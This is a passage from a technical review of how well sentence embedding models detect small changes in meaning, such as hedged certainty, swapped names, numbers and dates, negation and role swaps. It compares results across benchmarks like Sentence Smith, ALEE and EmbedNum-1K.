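Belem and colleagues provide a larger test on scientific text. They had two language models minimally edit 400 findings to make one version of each sound more certain and another less certain. The median edit changed two words to raise certainty and three or four to lower it. Three of the researchers checked a sample and largely agreed on which sentence in a pair was more certain. With the compact encoder mdbr-leaf-mt, the median cosine similarity between original and edited sentences was close to 1 for both kinds of edit.

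The researchers took the high cosines as evidence that the edits had preserved the meaning, and dropped a few low-scoring pairs, leaving 790 less certain and 786 more certain pairs. But an encoder that is nearly insensitive to certainty would also give high cosines. The researchers didn't compare the edited sentences with paraphrases of equal certainty, so it is unclear which the encoder would place closer to the originals.

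Models trained to rate certainty also had trouble with strengthened claims. One model that Belem and colleagues tested gave clearly lower ratings when an edit reduced certainty, but its median rating barely moved when an edit increased it. They attribute this to ratings that were already near the top of the scale. Strengthening may therefore be harder to detect than weakening when the original sentence already sounds confident.

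The global warming example from the first section also has a hedged version, which says there is not enough evidence to claim that global warming is real. Truong and colleagues report that MPNet gave this version a cosine of 0.72 with the original, compared with 0.81 for the hoax sentence, so the encoder placed doubt further from the original than outright denial. This may be because the hoax sentence shares more words with the original. Similarly, Frias found that a check on rewritten instructions did especially badly when "must" became "should".

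### Why filters discard strengthened claims

Evidence may be lacking partly because of how researchers filter foils. "Will reduce" entails "may reduce", but not the reverse. The two claims therefore don't contradict each other, and two of the three filters below discard the pair.

| Filter | What happens to "may reduce" → "will reduce" |
|---|---|
| Keep only contradictions, as in Li and colleagues' main test sets | Discarded |
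| Reject a foil if either sentence clearly entails the other, as in *ALEE* | Discarded |
| Reject a foil only if each sentence entails the other | Kept |

Li and colleagues generally recommend the last rule, the looser one, for edits meant to change a sentence's meaning. They used the stricter rule for their main test sets to be more certain that the foils were valid. A test of causal strengthening needs the looser rule and another check that the edit made the claim stronger.

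"The drug reduces pain" normally implies that taking the drug is associated with less pain, so entailment also runs in one direction here. But "The drug may reduce pain" and "Use of the drug was associated with less pain" don't entail each other, because the first is a tentative claim about cause and the second is a claim about association that doesn't specify the cause. They form a neutral pair, which a filter that keeps only contradictions would also discard.

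Some systems for checking scientific claims avoid the problem by giving unsupported causal claims their own label. *ScienceJudge* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses five labels, including one for contradictions and one for causal explanations that the evidence doesn't support. It tests systems that compare a sentence with its evidence, not encoders. The language model GPT-5.5 scored 0.16 on the causal label by F1, a measure that reflects both missed errors and false alarms. Instructions on how to tell easily confused labels apart raised the score to 0.90, so much of the difficulty lay in defining the error for the model.

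Researchers also disagree about whether an encoder should separate the two sentences. Tan and colleagues label a strengthened sentence differently from the original. Truong and colleagues instead train an encoder to treat a sentence and its hedged version as a match. In one of their benchmarks, the target score is 1 for a hedged pair, 0 for a pair with a "no evidence" version, and −1 for a pair with a negated version. By that standard, BGE-small's score of 0.92 for "might" is a good result. Truong and colleagues also note that none of their benchmarks explicitly measures hedging.

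A triplet test would also need a paraphrase that keeps the original "may", and language models are unreliable at writing such paraphrases. Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase scientific findings, and a separate model judged that certainty had changed in 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases, depending on which model wrote them. Across their tasks, most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. If a test uses a model-written paraphrase as the correct match, that match may be a strengthened claim.

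## Do encoders notice a changed name, number or date?

Filters that keep only contradictions tend to discard foils with a changed name, number or date, because the original sentence and the foil could both be true. None of the four edits in *ALEE* swaps a name, number or date. Most of the evidence comes from separate tests of numbers and from search benchmarks. In these tests, encoders usually detect the change in text, but the size of their response depends more on the wording than on the facts.

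### Making a name foil

To make a name foil, a program runs an entity recogniser, which finds the names in a sentence and labels each by type, and then replaces one of them. *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials* (Nolano, Blum and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of replacement, using the example "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa".

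| Replacement | Source of the new name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same role | The same position in another sentence about the same relation | *Michelangelo* painted the Mona Lisa |
| Same type | A sentence about another relation, with a name of the same type | *Barack Obama* painted the Mona Lisa |
| Different type | A sentence about another relation, with a name of another type | *Stratolaunch* painted the Mona Lisa |

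Swaps between names of the same type should be the hardest for an encoder to detect, especially when the new name also fits the role. Michelangelo and Leonardo appear in similar contexts, so an encoder is likely to give them similar vectors, and the new sentence is as natural as the old one. Putting Stratolaunch, an aerospace company, in the same place makes the sentence nonsense, so an encoder could detect that swap by its strangeness alone.

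Nolano and colleagues provide indirect support for this ordering. They tested relation extractors, which label the relation between two names, such as "created". Replacing the names leaves the relation unchanged, so it should not affect the label. The systems' average F1 score was 68.0 on the original sentences, but when both names were replaced it fell to 48.1 for same-role swaps, 39.2 for same-type swaps and 16.0 for different-type swaps. Same-role swaps, the most natural replacements, thus affected the systems least. In a foil test the encoder's output is supposed to change, so same-role swaps should be the hardest.

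The new name also has to change the meaning. Replacing "New York" with "NYC" doesn't, and replacing "Norway" with "Oslo" makes the claim more specific without contradicting it. A list of names sorted by type doesn't prevent either mistake, so the program needs data on which names are aliases and which places contain others.

Researchers used such swaps to train factual-consistency checkers before they used them to test encoders. FactCC, a 2020 system that judges whether a summary agrees with its source document, was trained on errors generated by rules. Its developers replaced names, numbers and dates with others from the same document, swapped pronouns and negated sentences. Using replacements from the document keeps the false claim on topic, so a checker can't reject it just because a name doesn't appear in the document.

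*QRelScore* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows why a measure based on matching words has difficulty detecting a changed detail. In its example text, Jack drives his car to the bazaar to buy milk and honey. The question "Where did Jack buy his milk and honey?" scored 0.905 for relevance, and "Where did Jack buy his car?" scored 0.816, although the text doesn't answer it. "Car" appears in the text, so the measure finds a good match for every word. The scores come from BERT's word vectors rather than a comparison of sentence embeddings, but shared words can mislead both methods.

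### What encoders do with names

Few researchers have directly measured how encoders respond to name swaps. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) compared 50 names that all began with "John", such as John Adams and John Hamm. With cosine similarity, pairs with different surnames always scored lower than pairs with the same name. With the dot product, which doesn't correct for vector length, the two groups were hard to separate. The cosine result is only modestly reassuring, because identical texts always have a cosine of 1. It shows that a new surname moves the embedding, but it doesn't show whether a rewording would move it just as far.

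Encoders do less well on longer texts. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compared biographies written by language models with the true ones. The mean similarity was 0.88 for the 84,518 answers in which the model had recognised the person and 0.80 for the 43,831 in which it hadn't but wrote a biography anyway. The scores overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate the two groups. An invented biography of a computer scientist resembles a real one in topic and style, even if most of its facts are wrong. A single wrong name in such a text would probably change the similarity even less.

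Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026) illustrate the same problem in *From Semantics to Style* with two pairs of sentences, one differing in vocabulary and the other in subject. People would see the second pair as having different meanings, but the encoder's similarity changes more with vocabulary than with subject.

Evidence on rare names comes from dense retrievers, search systems that rank documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, measured how often such systems can find a given entity:

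1. They represented each entity by the first paragraph of its Wikipedia page.
2. They used a related entity from the database Wikidata as the query. For a church called St. Martin's, this could be "Romanesque architecture".
3. They ranked the target among 799 entities with no direct link to the query and counted a hit if it came in the top 50.

The retriever Contriever had an average hit rate of about 0.11, compared with 0.06 (50/800) expected by chance, though other retrievers did better. The rate varied widely between entities, and a simple model could predict much of that variation from an entity's embedding alone. An encoder's performance on name foils may therefore depend on which names the test uses, and an average over famous names could hide failures on obscure ones.

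Earlier work found a gap between common and rare names. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) tested retrievers on questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" Dense retrievers did far worse than word matching, and did well only on common entities unless their training had included the same question pattern. *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) separated the two factors by training on some entities and some relations, such as place of birth, and testing on others. Retrievers trained on the relation but not the entity did almost as well as those trained on both, while training on the entity but not the relation helped much less. Unfamiliar names may therefore be a smaller problem than unfamiliar kinds of question.

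*Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) presents a newer benchmark of 3,024 short image captions and 404 brief queries, such as "watermelon", with a relevance label for every pair. On queries for a single entity, BM25, the word-matching formula, beat a small BGE encoder on 40% of queries and lost on 28%. On queries with complex conditions, the encoder won on 73% and lost on 7%. Most of the entities are ordinary things rather than named people or places, but the result shows that an encoder can miss a word that is in the text, even when the text is only a sentence long.

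### Making a number foil

Numbers are easier to find and replace than names, because a simple pattern can match them. The difficulty of the foil depends on four choices:

- **Size of the change.** Market share that "grew by 20%" is very different from market share that "grew by 2%". A change from 20% to 21% might not matter to most readers.
- **Number of digits.** Changing 2019 to 2009 alters one digit of four, while changing it to 1987 alters all four.
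- **Unit.** Changing "2 kilometers" to "2 meters" leaves the number alone but divides the distance by a thousand. "2000 meters" looks less like the original and means the same.
- **Format.** The same quantity can appear as 0.08 or 8%, and 24 can appear as "twenty-four".

The unit example is a complete triplet, with "2 kilometers" as the anchor, "2000 meters" as the paraphrase and "2 meters" as the foil. The program also has to skip approximate numbers, since changing "about 1,000 patients" to "about 1,003 patients" hardly alters the claim.

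### EmbedNum-1K: which answer satisfies the question?

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces EmbedNum-1K, the largest test of numbers in ordinary sentences. It contains 1,000 questions about finance, each with two answers that differ only in the number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer is "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" and the wrong one is "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". An encoder passes a question if the right answer has the higher cosine similarity to it.

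The researchers started from 4,966 questions paired with database queries. They kept the 545 whose query contained exactly one number and a "greater than" or "less than" sign, and excluded any that involved time. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, then wrote the opposite of each question, so that "above 200" became "below 200". From the originals and their opposites, the researchers selected 1,000 questions, balanced between the two directions, and the same model wrote the answers. The original numbers were integers from 1 to 999, and 17 further versions of the dataset used other formats.

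The 13 encoders had a mean accuracy of 0.54 across all formats, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Encoders built on large language models averaged 0.56, and the smaller BERT-like ones averaged 0.51. The table shows accuracy for some of the formats.

| Format | Example | Mean of 13 encoders | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer from 1 to 999 | 235 | 51.9% | 53.7% | 51.5% |
| One digit | 8 | 55.9% | 62.5% | 53.0% |
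| One digit, divided by 10 | 0.8 | 61.6% | 69.2% | 52.5% |
| One digit with a percent sign | 8% | 59.7% | 69.9% | 53.8% |
| Two decimal places | 8.67 | 51.1% | 52.9% | 51.9% |
| One digit, multiplied by 1,000 | 8000 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 53.2% |
| Four digits | 3035 | 50.0% | 52.3% | 50.3% |

With 1,000 questions, guessing would usually give a score between 47% and 53%, so most of MPNet's scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. The best single result was 74.2%, by NV-Embed-v2 on numbers such as 0.8. Fin-E5, a version of e5-mistral-7b-instruct trained on financial text, did no better overall than the original, although all the questions are about finance.

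These scores don't show that encoders fail to notice a changed number, because an encoder could place the two answers far apart without tending to put the right one closer to the question. The question contains neither answer's number, so the embeddings have to reflect that 20 is over 15 and 5 isn't, even though the encoder processes the question and each answer separately.

Deng and colleagues found markedly higher accuracy on "above" questions than on "below" questions, which supports this reading. An encoder that always preferred the larger number would get every "above" question right and every "below" question wrong, for a total of 50%. Shared digits could produce such a preference. If the threshold is 200, the answer 220 starts with the same digit as the threshold and 180 does not, whichever direction the question asks about.

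### Matching digits instead of quantities

Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, gave 24 encoders short phrases such as "2 meters" and tested whether closer quantities had higher cosine similarity. The embedding of "2 meters", for example, should be closer to that of "2.5 meters" than to that of "7 meters". The encoders got 68.1% of these comparisons right on average, against 50% by chance, and the best got 75.4%. Model size made little difference, with the Qwen3 encoders of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters scoring 69.4%, 69.9% and 68.8%.

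Both all-mpnet-base-v2 and the smallest Qwen3 encoder placed 2.5 closer to 7.5 than to 3, whether the unit was meters, kilograms, liters or seconds. In value, 2.5 is much closer to 3, but it looks more like 7.5 because both end in ".5".

To test this explanation, the researchers drew 50 whole numbers and 50 numbers with five decimal places, all between −1,000 and 1,000. For every pair, they compared the cosine with how close the numbers are in value and with how few single-character insertions, deletions or replacements turn one into the other. For 19 of the 24 encoders, similarity of the text predicted the cosine better than closeness in value did. The gap was widest for Google's embeddinggemma-300m, with rank correlations of 0.52 for the text and 0.03 for the value. The smallest Qwen3 encoder had correlations of 0.48 and 0.12.

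The encoders also handled changes of unit poorly. Phrases for the same quantity, such as "1 meter" and "100 centimeters", should have a cosine near 1 whatever the size of the quantity. No pair of units achieved this in the two encoders that Opitz and Michail examined most closely. The best match, between seconds and milliseconds in Qwen3, reached about 0.9. Qwen3 also gave "nine liters" a low similarity to every quantity written in digits, including "9 liters". In a triplet test, a correct conversion could therefore score as less similar to the original than a foil that changes a single digit.

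Matching digits is sometimes useful, as with product codes and version numbers, where 3.11 and 3.12 are different labels rather than nearby quantities. The phrases in this test were also very short, and the other words in a longer sentence could raise or lower the effect of a number.

### Why numbers are hard

The tokenizer, which divides text into pieces before the network processes it, may make changed numbers and dates harder to notice. Common words stay whole, but long numbers often break up. The number "1,100" can become "1", "," and "100". *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of the date "20250312", which becomes "202", "503" and "12", pieces that don't line up with the year, month and day. In its tests of language models, heavy fragmentation was associated with accuracy drops of up to 10 points on uncommon dates, such as historical ones. Larger models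 reassembled the pieces more quickly across their layers. An encoder also has to fit the reassembled number into a single vector for the whole text.

Deng and colleagues point out that the formats most likely to break up, such as 3035, 3,035 and 8.67, are also among those with the lowest scores. Three results suggest that the tokenizer is at most part of the cause:

- Writing the numbers out in words, which the tokenizer mostly keeps whole, improved most encoders only slightly.
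- Qwen3's tokenizer splits every number into single digits, so "0.8" takes more pieces than "8". Its accuracy was nevertheless higher on numbers like 0.8.
- Seven of the encoders that Opitz and Michail tested split numbers into digits. Their cosines had an average rank correlation of 0.14 with closeness in value, compared with 0.16 for the other 17.

*ALEE* found lower scores for languages whose words the tokenizer splits into more pieces. These languages also tend to be rare in the training data, so this result doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect either.

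The number of significant figures, the digits that carry a number's precision, fits the results somewhat better. In EmbedNum-1K, mean accuracy fell as the count of significant figures rose. But accuracy was still at chance for 8000, which has only one non-zero digit, so magnitude or length must also matter.

Training data offer a more general explanation. Encoders can reject most random non-matching texts by topic alone, and Opitz and Michail suspect that contrastive training does too little to make them arrange quantities in order. Adding more numbers to the data may not help. Deng and colleagues used the length of a number's vector as a rough sign of how often it had appeared in training and found no consistent advantage for common numbers. An encoder probably needs examples in which the number decides whether two texts match. *NumColBERT* (2026) applies this idea to a search system that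 keeps one vector per word piece instead of one per text, adding training tasks that require numerical understanding.

A third cause is the unchanged text around the edit. Deng and colleagues put every number from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholder and compared each version with the next. In Qwen3-Embedding-8B, nearly all the cosines were close to 1, whereas the numbers alone were less alike. When they shortened the questions to "Which number is above 200?" and the answers to "220" and "180", most encoders became more accurate. *ALEE* found a similar effect of length for other edits. Scores were about 15% to 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, with only one sentence changed in each foil.

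*Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* calls this conflict the granularity dilemma. It reports that training the BGE encoder to match captions with both summaries and keywords raised its score for ranking captions from 78.9 to 91.8 out of 100, but lowered its score for finding products from 64.6 to 60.2. Making an encoder more sensitive to every detail can make it worse at judging which detail matters. For the search "Alone Season 2 Chinese Edition", for example, an encoder trained on keywords could give too much weight to "Season 2" or "Chinese" and too little to *Alone*, the name of the show.

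It is still unclear whether embeddings contain the number at all. Opitz and Michail trained a linear probe to predict distance from the differences between two embeddings. The probe raised the mean rank correlation only from 0.33 to 0.36, and no encoder exceeded 0.52. For hedges and for negation in CLIP, reading the embeddings differently recovered much more.

Deng and colleagues instead trained a probe to read the number itself from the embedding of an answer, and report that this worked better for the BERT-like encoders. Their figures don't support that conclusion. All 13 values of adjusted R², which should be at most 1, are above 1. The formula gives such values when the embedding has more dimensions than there are test sentences, and a higher value then means a worse fit. Assuming 300 test sentences, the figures imply that the probe explained about 90% of the variation for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small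 and none for MiniLM-L6, which had the highest adjusted value. The number may be readable from some embeddings even though it has little effect on their cosine similarities.

### Dates

EmbedNum-1K excludes dates because they are more complex to compare. A date foil can be as simple as a neighbouring year. *Efficient Temporal-aware Matryoshka Adaptation for Temporal Information Retrieval* (2026) uses a language model to write non-matching passages for training and counts 2009 as a valid mismatch for a query about 2010. *TEMPO* (2026), a search benchmark, uses a wider range of hard negatives. The only ones that resemble foils discuss the right topic in the wrong period. Others are vague about time or cover only one of the periods that the query asks about.

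One date can also contain another, which makes it harder to decide which answer is correct. A passage about 12 March 2020 may answer a question about 2020, but a passage about 2020 in general doesn't answer a question about 12 March. Cosine similarity can't capture this difference because it is the same in both directions.

Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPS*, handle dates with a separate module. To produce its training targets, they convert each time expression into an interval of days and replace the interval with a bell curve. The curve's mean *μ* is the middle of the interval, and its variance *σ*² is the squared number of days divided by 12. The mismatch between a first date and a second is

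*D* = ½ ln(*σ*₂² / *σ*₁²) + (*σ*₁² + (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)²) / (2*σ*₂²) − ½

and the target similarity is 1 / (1 + *D*). If both dates are 2020, *D* is 0 and the similarity is 1. For a day in the middle of 2020 compared with the whole year, the similarity is 0.16, and in the opposite direction it is almost 0. For 2019 compared with 2020 it is 0.14. The target therefore separates a wrong year from the exact year very clearly, but hardly separates it from a correct date that is more precise.

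Search ranks passages by a mix of the module's score and the encoder's cosine. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank on two benchmarks. For each query, a system gets 1 if the first correct passage is at the top of its list, ½ if it is second, ⅓ if it is third, and so on. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores over all queries.

| Encoder | TimeQA, alone | TimeQA, with time module | TS-Retriever, alone | TS-Retriever, with time module |
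|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| E5-base | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| BGE-large | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

In TimeQA, the candidate passages for a question come from one article and differ mainly in the period they cover. The module alone (0.46) and SUTime, a rule-based program for recognising dates (0.47), used only time expressions, yet both beat all four encoders. The encoders' cosine similarities therefore poorly reflected information that simple rules could extract.

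TS-Retriever also contains passages on the same topic with the wrong dates, but three of the four encoders did well on it without the time module. Of the top five passages, 42% were correct for E5-base and 36% for TSContriever, which had been trained on questions with altered dates. Adding the time module raised E5-base's figure only to 45%. Sensitivity to dates thus varies considerably between encoders, and a general-purpose encoder can be more sensitive than a specialised one.

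## Which kinds of change do encoders miss most often?

Ranking kinds of edit by difficulty requires testing the same encoders on several of them. In the two largest studies that do this, Sentence Smith and its successor *ALEE*, encoders on average miss negation less often than other edits, while the order of the other edits changes from one dataset to the next. Negation looks like one of the hardest edits in Sentence Smith and the easiest in *ALEE*, but most of this difference disappears after correcting for how many foils of each kind Sentence Smith contains.

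### Sentence Smith's failures by kind of edit

Li and colleagues ran 29 encoders on their PAWS and ChatGPT sets and measured how often the foil was at least as close to the anchor as the paraphrase was. This happened in 31% of cases for antonyms, 29% for negation, 21% for role swaps, 10% for deletions and 9% for more general terms. These figures come from the February 2025 preprint of the paper, which was published that November. In the preprint, Li and colleagues conclude that encoders don't capture negation and antonyms well.

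These percentages are almost certainly shares of all the failures, not failure rates for each kind of edit. They add up to 100%, and the preprint describes the 9% as a share of the encoders' confusions. The average failure rate across all foils and encoders is also about 37%, higher than any of the five figures. Negations and antonyms make up two-thirds of the foils, so they would produce most of the failures even if every kind of edit were equally hard.

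The table corrects for this by multiplying the 37% by each edit's share of failures and dividing by its share of foils. This calculation assumes that the failures come from both sets and all 29 encoders.

| Edit | Share of foils | Share of failures | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 37% | 29% | 29% |
| Antonym | 30% | 31% | 39% |
| Deletion | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| More general term | 8% | 9% | 42% |
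| Role swap | 16% | 21% | 49% |

The middle three rates are too close to rank. The result for negation is firmer because it holds whichever set the failures come from. Negation makes up 37% of the foils in the ChatGPT set and 40% in the PAWS set but only 29% of the failures, so encoders miss it less often than average. By the same check, role swaps are harder than average. A clean role swap keeps every word, so an encoder can detect it only from word order.

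Encoders differ widely in ways the averages don't show. On the ChatGPT set, sentence-t5-large did well on every kind of edit, but a few encoders ranked 40% or fewer of the negation triplets correctly, which is worse than guessing. Li and colleagues call all-mpnet-base-v2 the most robust encoder across the five edits.

The same encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, did badly in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, which edits dictionary definitions in five ways and describes inserted negation as the hardest. Without further training, it had an AUROC of 0.470 on negated definitions, while an encoder that ignored the "not" would score about 0.5. An encoder's performance on negation in news sentences and questions may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on negation in definitions.

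### The same edits with translations

*ALEE* applies the same edits except deletion, with a translation of the English sentence as the anchor. The study tested 17 encoders on three collections of translated text. The table shows triplet accuracy averaged over the encoders.

| Collection | Languages | Negation | Role swap | Antonym | More general term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | 200 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
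| WMT24++ | 61 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| BOUQuET | 275 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Negation is the easiest edit in every row, but its lead over the next easiest ranges from one point on WMT24++ to six on BOUQuET. The other three edits lie within about two points of each other, and their order varies by row. Antonyms, for example, come second on FLORES-200 and last on BOUQuET. Role swaps, the hardest edit in Sentence Smith by the estimate above, are only slightly harder than the others on two collections.

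### Why did negation look so different in the two studies?

After the correction, the studies agree on which edit is easiest on average. Three differences between them could still affect whether negation leads and by how much.

Using translations as anchors, as *ALEE* does, doesn't explain why negation comes out as the easiest change to detect. In Sentence Smith, the anchor and the foil are both in English and share most of their words. Inserting "not" removes none of those words, so an encoder that relies on them should find a negation foil especially hard to reject. In *ALEE*, the anchor is in another language, so neither English sentence has much of an advantage in wording. Negation should therefore have a larger lead in *ALEE*, but its lead is smaller, at one to six points compared with an estimated ten or so in Sentence Smith.

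Translations seem to make the task easier overall. LaBSE, the only encoder in both studies, had a triplet accuracy of 0.55 on Sentence Smith's ChatGPT set and between 0.82 and 0.92 on the three *ALEE* collections. Part of that gain comes from LaBSE having been trained to match translations.

Sentence Smith's filter kept only foils that clearly contradict the original, while *ALEE*'s also admits neutral ones. Negated sentences usually pass both filters, so the looser rule mainly adds subtler foils of the other kinds. This should also widen negation's lead in *ALEE*, but the lead is again smaller. Li and colleagues' experiment with neutral foils can't explain why, because it reports only each encoder's total score, not its score for each kind of edit.

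The difference in encoders has the best support. In *ALEE*, negation was the easiest edit for 15 of the 17 encoders on FLORES-200 and BOUQuET, but for only nine on WMT24++. LaBSE and nomic-embed-text-v2 were exceptions on all three. Negation was LaBSE's hardest edit on BOUQuET, where it scored 0.81 on negation and 0.85 on more general terms. A study with more encoders like LaBSE could reach the opposite ranking from the same foils.

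Instructions may also matter. *ALEE* gave some encoders a written instruction to represent every detail of the text and avoid matching hard negatives. One of them, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, scored 0.89 for negation on BOUQuET, while the related multilingual-e5-large, which received no instruction, scored 0.82. The two also differ in training, so the instruction may account for only part of the gap.

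Chiang and colleagues also found, using HEROS, that an encoder's training data largely determined how strongly it responded to "not". Negation's place in the ranking therefore depends on which encoders a study includes, and its lead in *ALEE* may partly reflect newer training methods.

### Where do names and numbers fit?

Neither study swaps names or numbers. *xSIM++* (Chen, Heffernan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier test of multilingual encoders, includes such swaps along with other edits. It concerns bitext mining, which means searching large collections of text for sentences that are translations of each other. The test adds foils to 997 English sentences, and an encoder has to find the right English sentence for each foreign one among all the originals and foils.

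Their rules produced 37,745 foils with changed names, 3,476 with changed numbers and 1,868 in a category called "causality alternation". That category combines antonyms, negation and stronger causal wording, so the test can't separate a missed "not" from a missed change of "may" to "will". Some edits are also far from minimal. One turns a sentence about Charles and the British Royal Family into one about M. Smith and "The University".

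Chen and colleagues examined which foils best predict an encoder's usefulness for bitext mining, not which edits encoders miss most often. For ten languages with little available text, they mined translations with different encoders, trained a translation system on each result and compared the systems' quality. They then counted how often the encoder with the better test score also led to the better translation system, across 550 pairs of encoders.

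| Foils in the test | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Numbers only | 60.7% |
| Causality alternation only | 63.1% |
| Names only | 65.5% |
| All three | 72.0% |

All three kinds of foil make the test much more informative. Names lead causality alternation by only about 13 of the 550 pairs. They also had the advantage of more foils, about 38 per sentence compared with fewer than four for numbers and two for causality alternation. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that names matter most.

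For a German–French test on news sentences, Michail and colleagues had GPT-4 write four distractors for each sentence, similar in wording to the true translation but different in meaning. An encoder passes if it ranks the true translation first. Encoders tuned for search did better when the researchers first translated the sentences into English, while encoders designed for bitext mining did best on the original German and French.

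The researchers also changed single words and measured how far the similarity moved. Changing proper nouns had a larger effect than changing any other part of speech, though the encoders differed in their sensitivity. A swapped name can therefore shift the similarity substantially, at least in news text. The encoder may still rank the altered sentence above a correct paraphrase or translation, which can lie further from the original.

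### Adding and removing text

Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, tested whether similarity falls in proportion to the amount of text that changes. They took documents such as news articles, product reviews and US bills. In some copies they inserted meaningless Latin-like filler equal to 15%, 50% or 100% of the document's length. From others they removed 15%, 50% or 90% of the text. If *p* is the proportion inserted or removed, the target similarity is

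1 − *p* / (1 + *p*) = 1 / (1 + *p*)

The score is 1 minus the average distance between the actual similarity and the target similarity. Token Jaccard scored 0.905, while the best of five commercial encoders scored 0.794. Goel and colleagues conclude that simple word-based measures are better at detecting changes in information.

This result is largely due to the choice of target. If a document has 100 distinct words and the filler adds 50 new ones, the two versions share 100 of 150 words, so their token Jaccard is 0.67, which is exactly 1 / (1 + 0.5). On insertions, Jaccard therefore scored 0.94 to 0.97 across the six collections, while the encoders scored 0.70 to 0.81. On removals, where Jaccard no longer follows the formula, it scored 0.83 to 0.87 and the encoders scored 0.74 to 0.89.

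The scale is also hard to interpret. The targets range from 0.50 to 0.87, so a program that gave every pair a similarity of 0.67 would score about 0.88, higher than any of the encoders. The filler leaves the document's content unchanged, so an encoder that correctly ignored it would lose points. These results therefore can't show whether encoders miss a deletion more often than an antonym or a "not".

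### Differences larger than those between edits

In any *ALEE* collection, scores for different kinds of edit differ by at most about seven points. Several other features of a test change the scores by more.

The paraphrase affects accuracy most. In Sentence Smith, the 29 encoders had an average triplet accuracy of 0.92 on the PAWS set and 0.58 on the ChatGPT set. On a score combining triplet accuracy and AUROC, 20 encoders exceeded 0.9 on PAWS, but only sentence-t5-large reached 0.8 on the ChatGPT set. It also had the best average over the two sets, at 0.87. The two sets have similar proportions of each kind of edit, so the loose wording of the ChatGPT paraphrases probably explains much of the drop.

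Encoders also tend to miss more changes in longer texts. Besides the drop of 15% to 16% for paragraphs, *ALEE* found a drop of 9.4% on WMT24++ from single sentences to texts of several sentences. The true effect could be larger, because the program edits the first sentence that yields a valid foil, so most edits probably fall near the beginning of a paragraph, where some encoders may detect them more easily.

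Accuracy also depends on the language. *ALEE* found that a language's average accuracy correlated with how much text it has in CC-100, a collection of web pages used to train several of the encoders. The rank correlation was 0.77 on FLORES-200 and 0.73 on BOUQuET. For gte-multilingual-base, whose makers disclose their training data by language, accuracy was more closely related to the number of sentence pairs in contrastive training than to the amount of text in the earlier word-guessing stage (correlations of 0.64 and 0.34 on WMT24++).

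A low score in a rare language may therefore have little to do with the edit. If an encoder represents the translation poorly, the original and the foil will look about equally close to it, and triplet accuracy will approach 0.5 for every kind of change. This also explains why average scores were highest on WMT24++, despite its longer texts. WMT24++ contains fewer rare languages, and its advantage disappeared when *ALEE* compared only the languages that all three collections share.

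Encoder rankings can also shift between languages. *ALEE* tested encoders on six written varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, and most scored 10% to 20% below their own averages. Among the 14 smaller encoders, gte-multilingual-base rose from ninth place on WMT24++ as a whole to fifth on Romansh.

An encoder's size does not reliably predict whether it will do best. In the Qwen3 family, whose encoders derive from language models that generate text, the average score over the three *ALEE* collections rose from 0.69 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.80 with 8 billion. LaBSE, with fewer than 0.6 billion, averaged 0.88. The comparison favors LaBSE, which was trained to match translations, and it covers many languages that an encoder may hardly have seen. On NevIR's English paragraphs, the best encoder had 7 billion parameters, though others of that size did poorly.

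General benchmarks are only a moderate guide to how well encoders handle the foils. Li and colleagues compared their ranking of encoders on the foils with the ranking on MTEB, a public leaderboard that combines tasks such as search, clustering and classification, and found a rank correlation of 0.54. Of the 29 encoders, cde-small-v1 ranked first on MTEB but nineteenth on the foils, and sentence-t5-large ranked first on the foils but sixteenth on MTEB.

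## Does a low score show that an encoder ignores meaning?

A low score alone does not show that an encoder ignores meaning. In most of the tests described so far, the foil shares more words with the anchor than the paraphrase does. An encoder can therefore fail because it does not represent the change in meaning, or because it represents the change but gives more weight to the wording. High scores can also mislead, for example if the foils are odd enough to stand out. Many tests lack the controls needed to rule out these explanations.

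### How wording gets tied to meaning

People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by adding or replacing a word or two, but they restate it by replacing most of the words. Frias argues that this pattern comes from language itself, not from any one test-maker's habits. Sentence pairs written without controlling for word overlap will therefore tend to share many words when their meanings differ and few when their meanings match.

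Crossing meaning with overlap gives four kinds of variant. For the anchor "A 2019 trial in Norway showed that the drug can reduce pain", they could be:

| | High overlap (0.85) | Low overlap (0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | A 2019 trial in Norway showed that the drug can *ease* pain. | One Norwegian experiment from 2019 found this medicine able to ease pain. |
| Opposite meaning | A 2019 trial in Norway showed that the drug can *increase* pain. | One Norwegian experiment from 2019 found this medicine able to worsen pain. |

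A natural test set compares only a paraphrase that changes the wording with a negative that changes the meaning but keeps most of the wording. An encoder passes this comparison only if the change in meaning affects its embedding more than the change in wording does.

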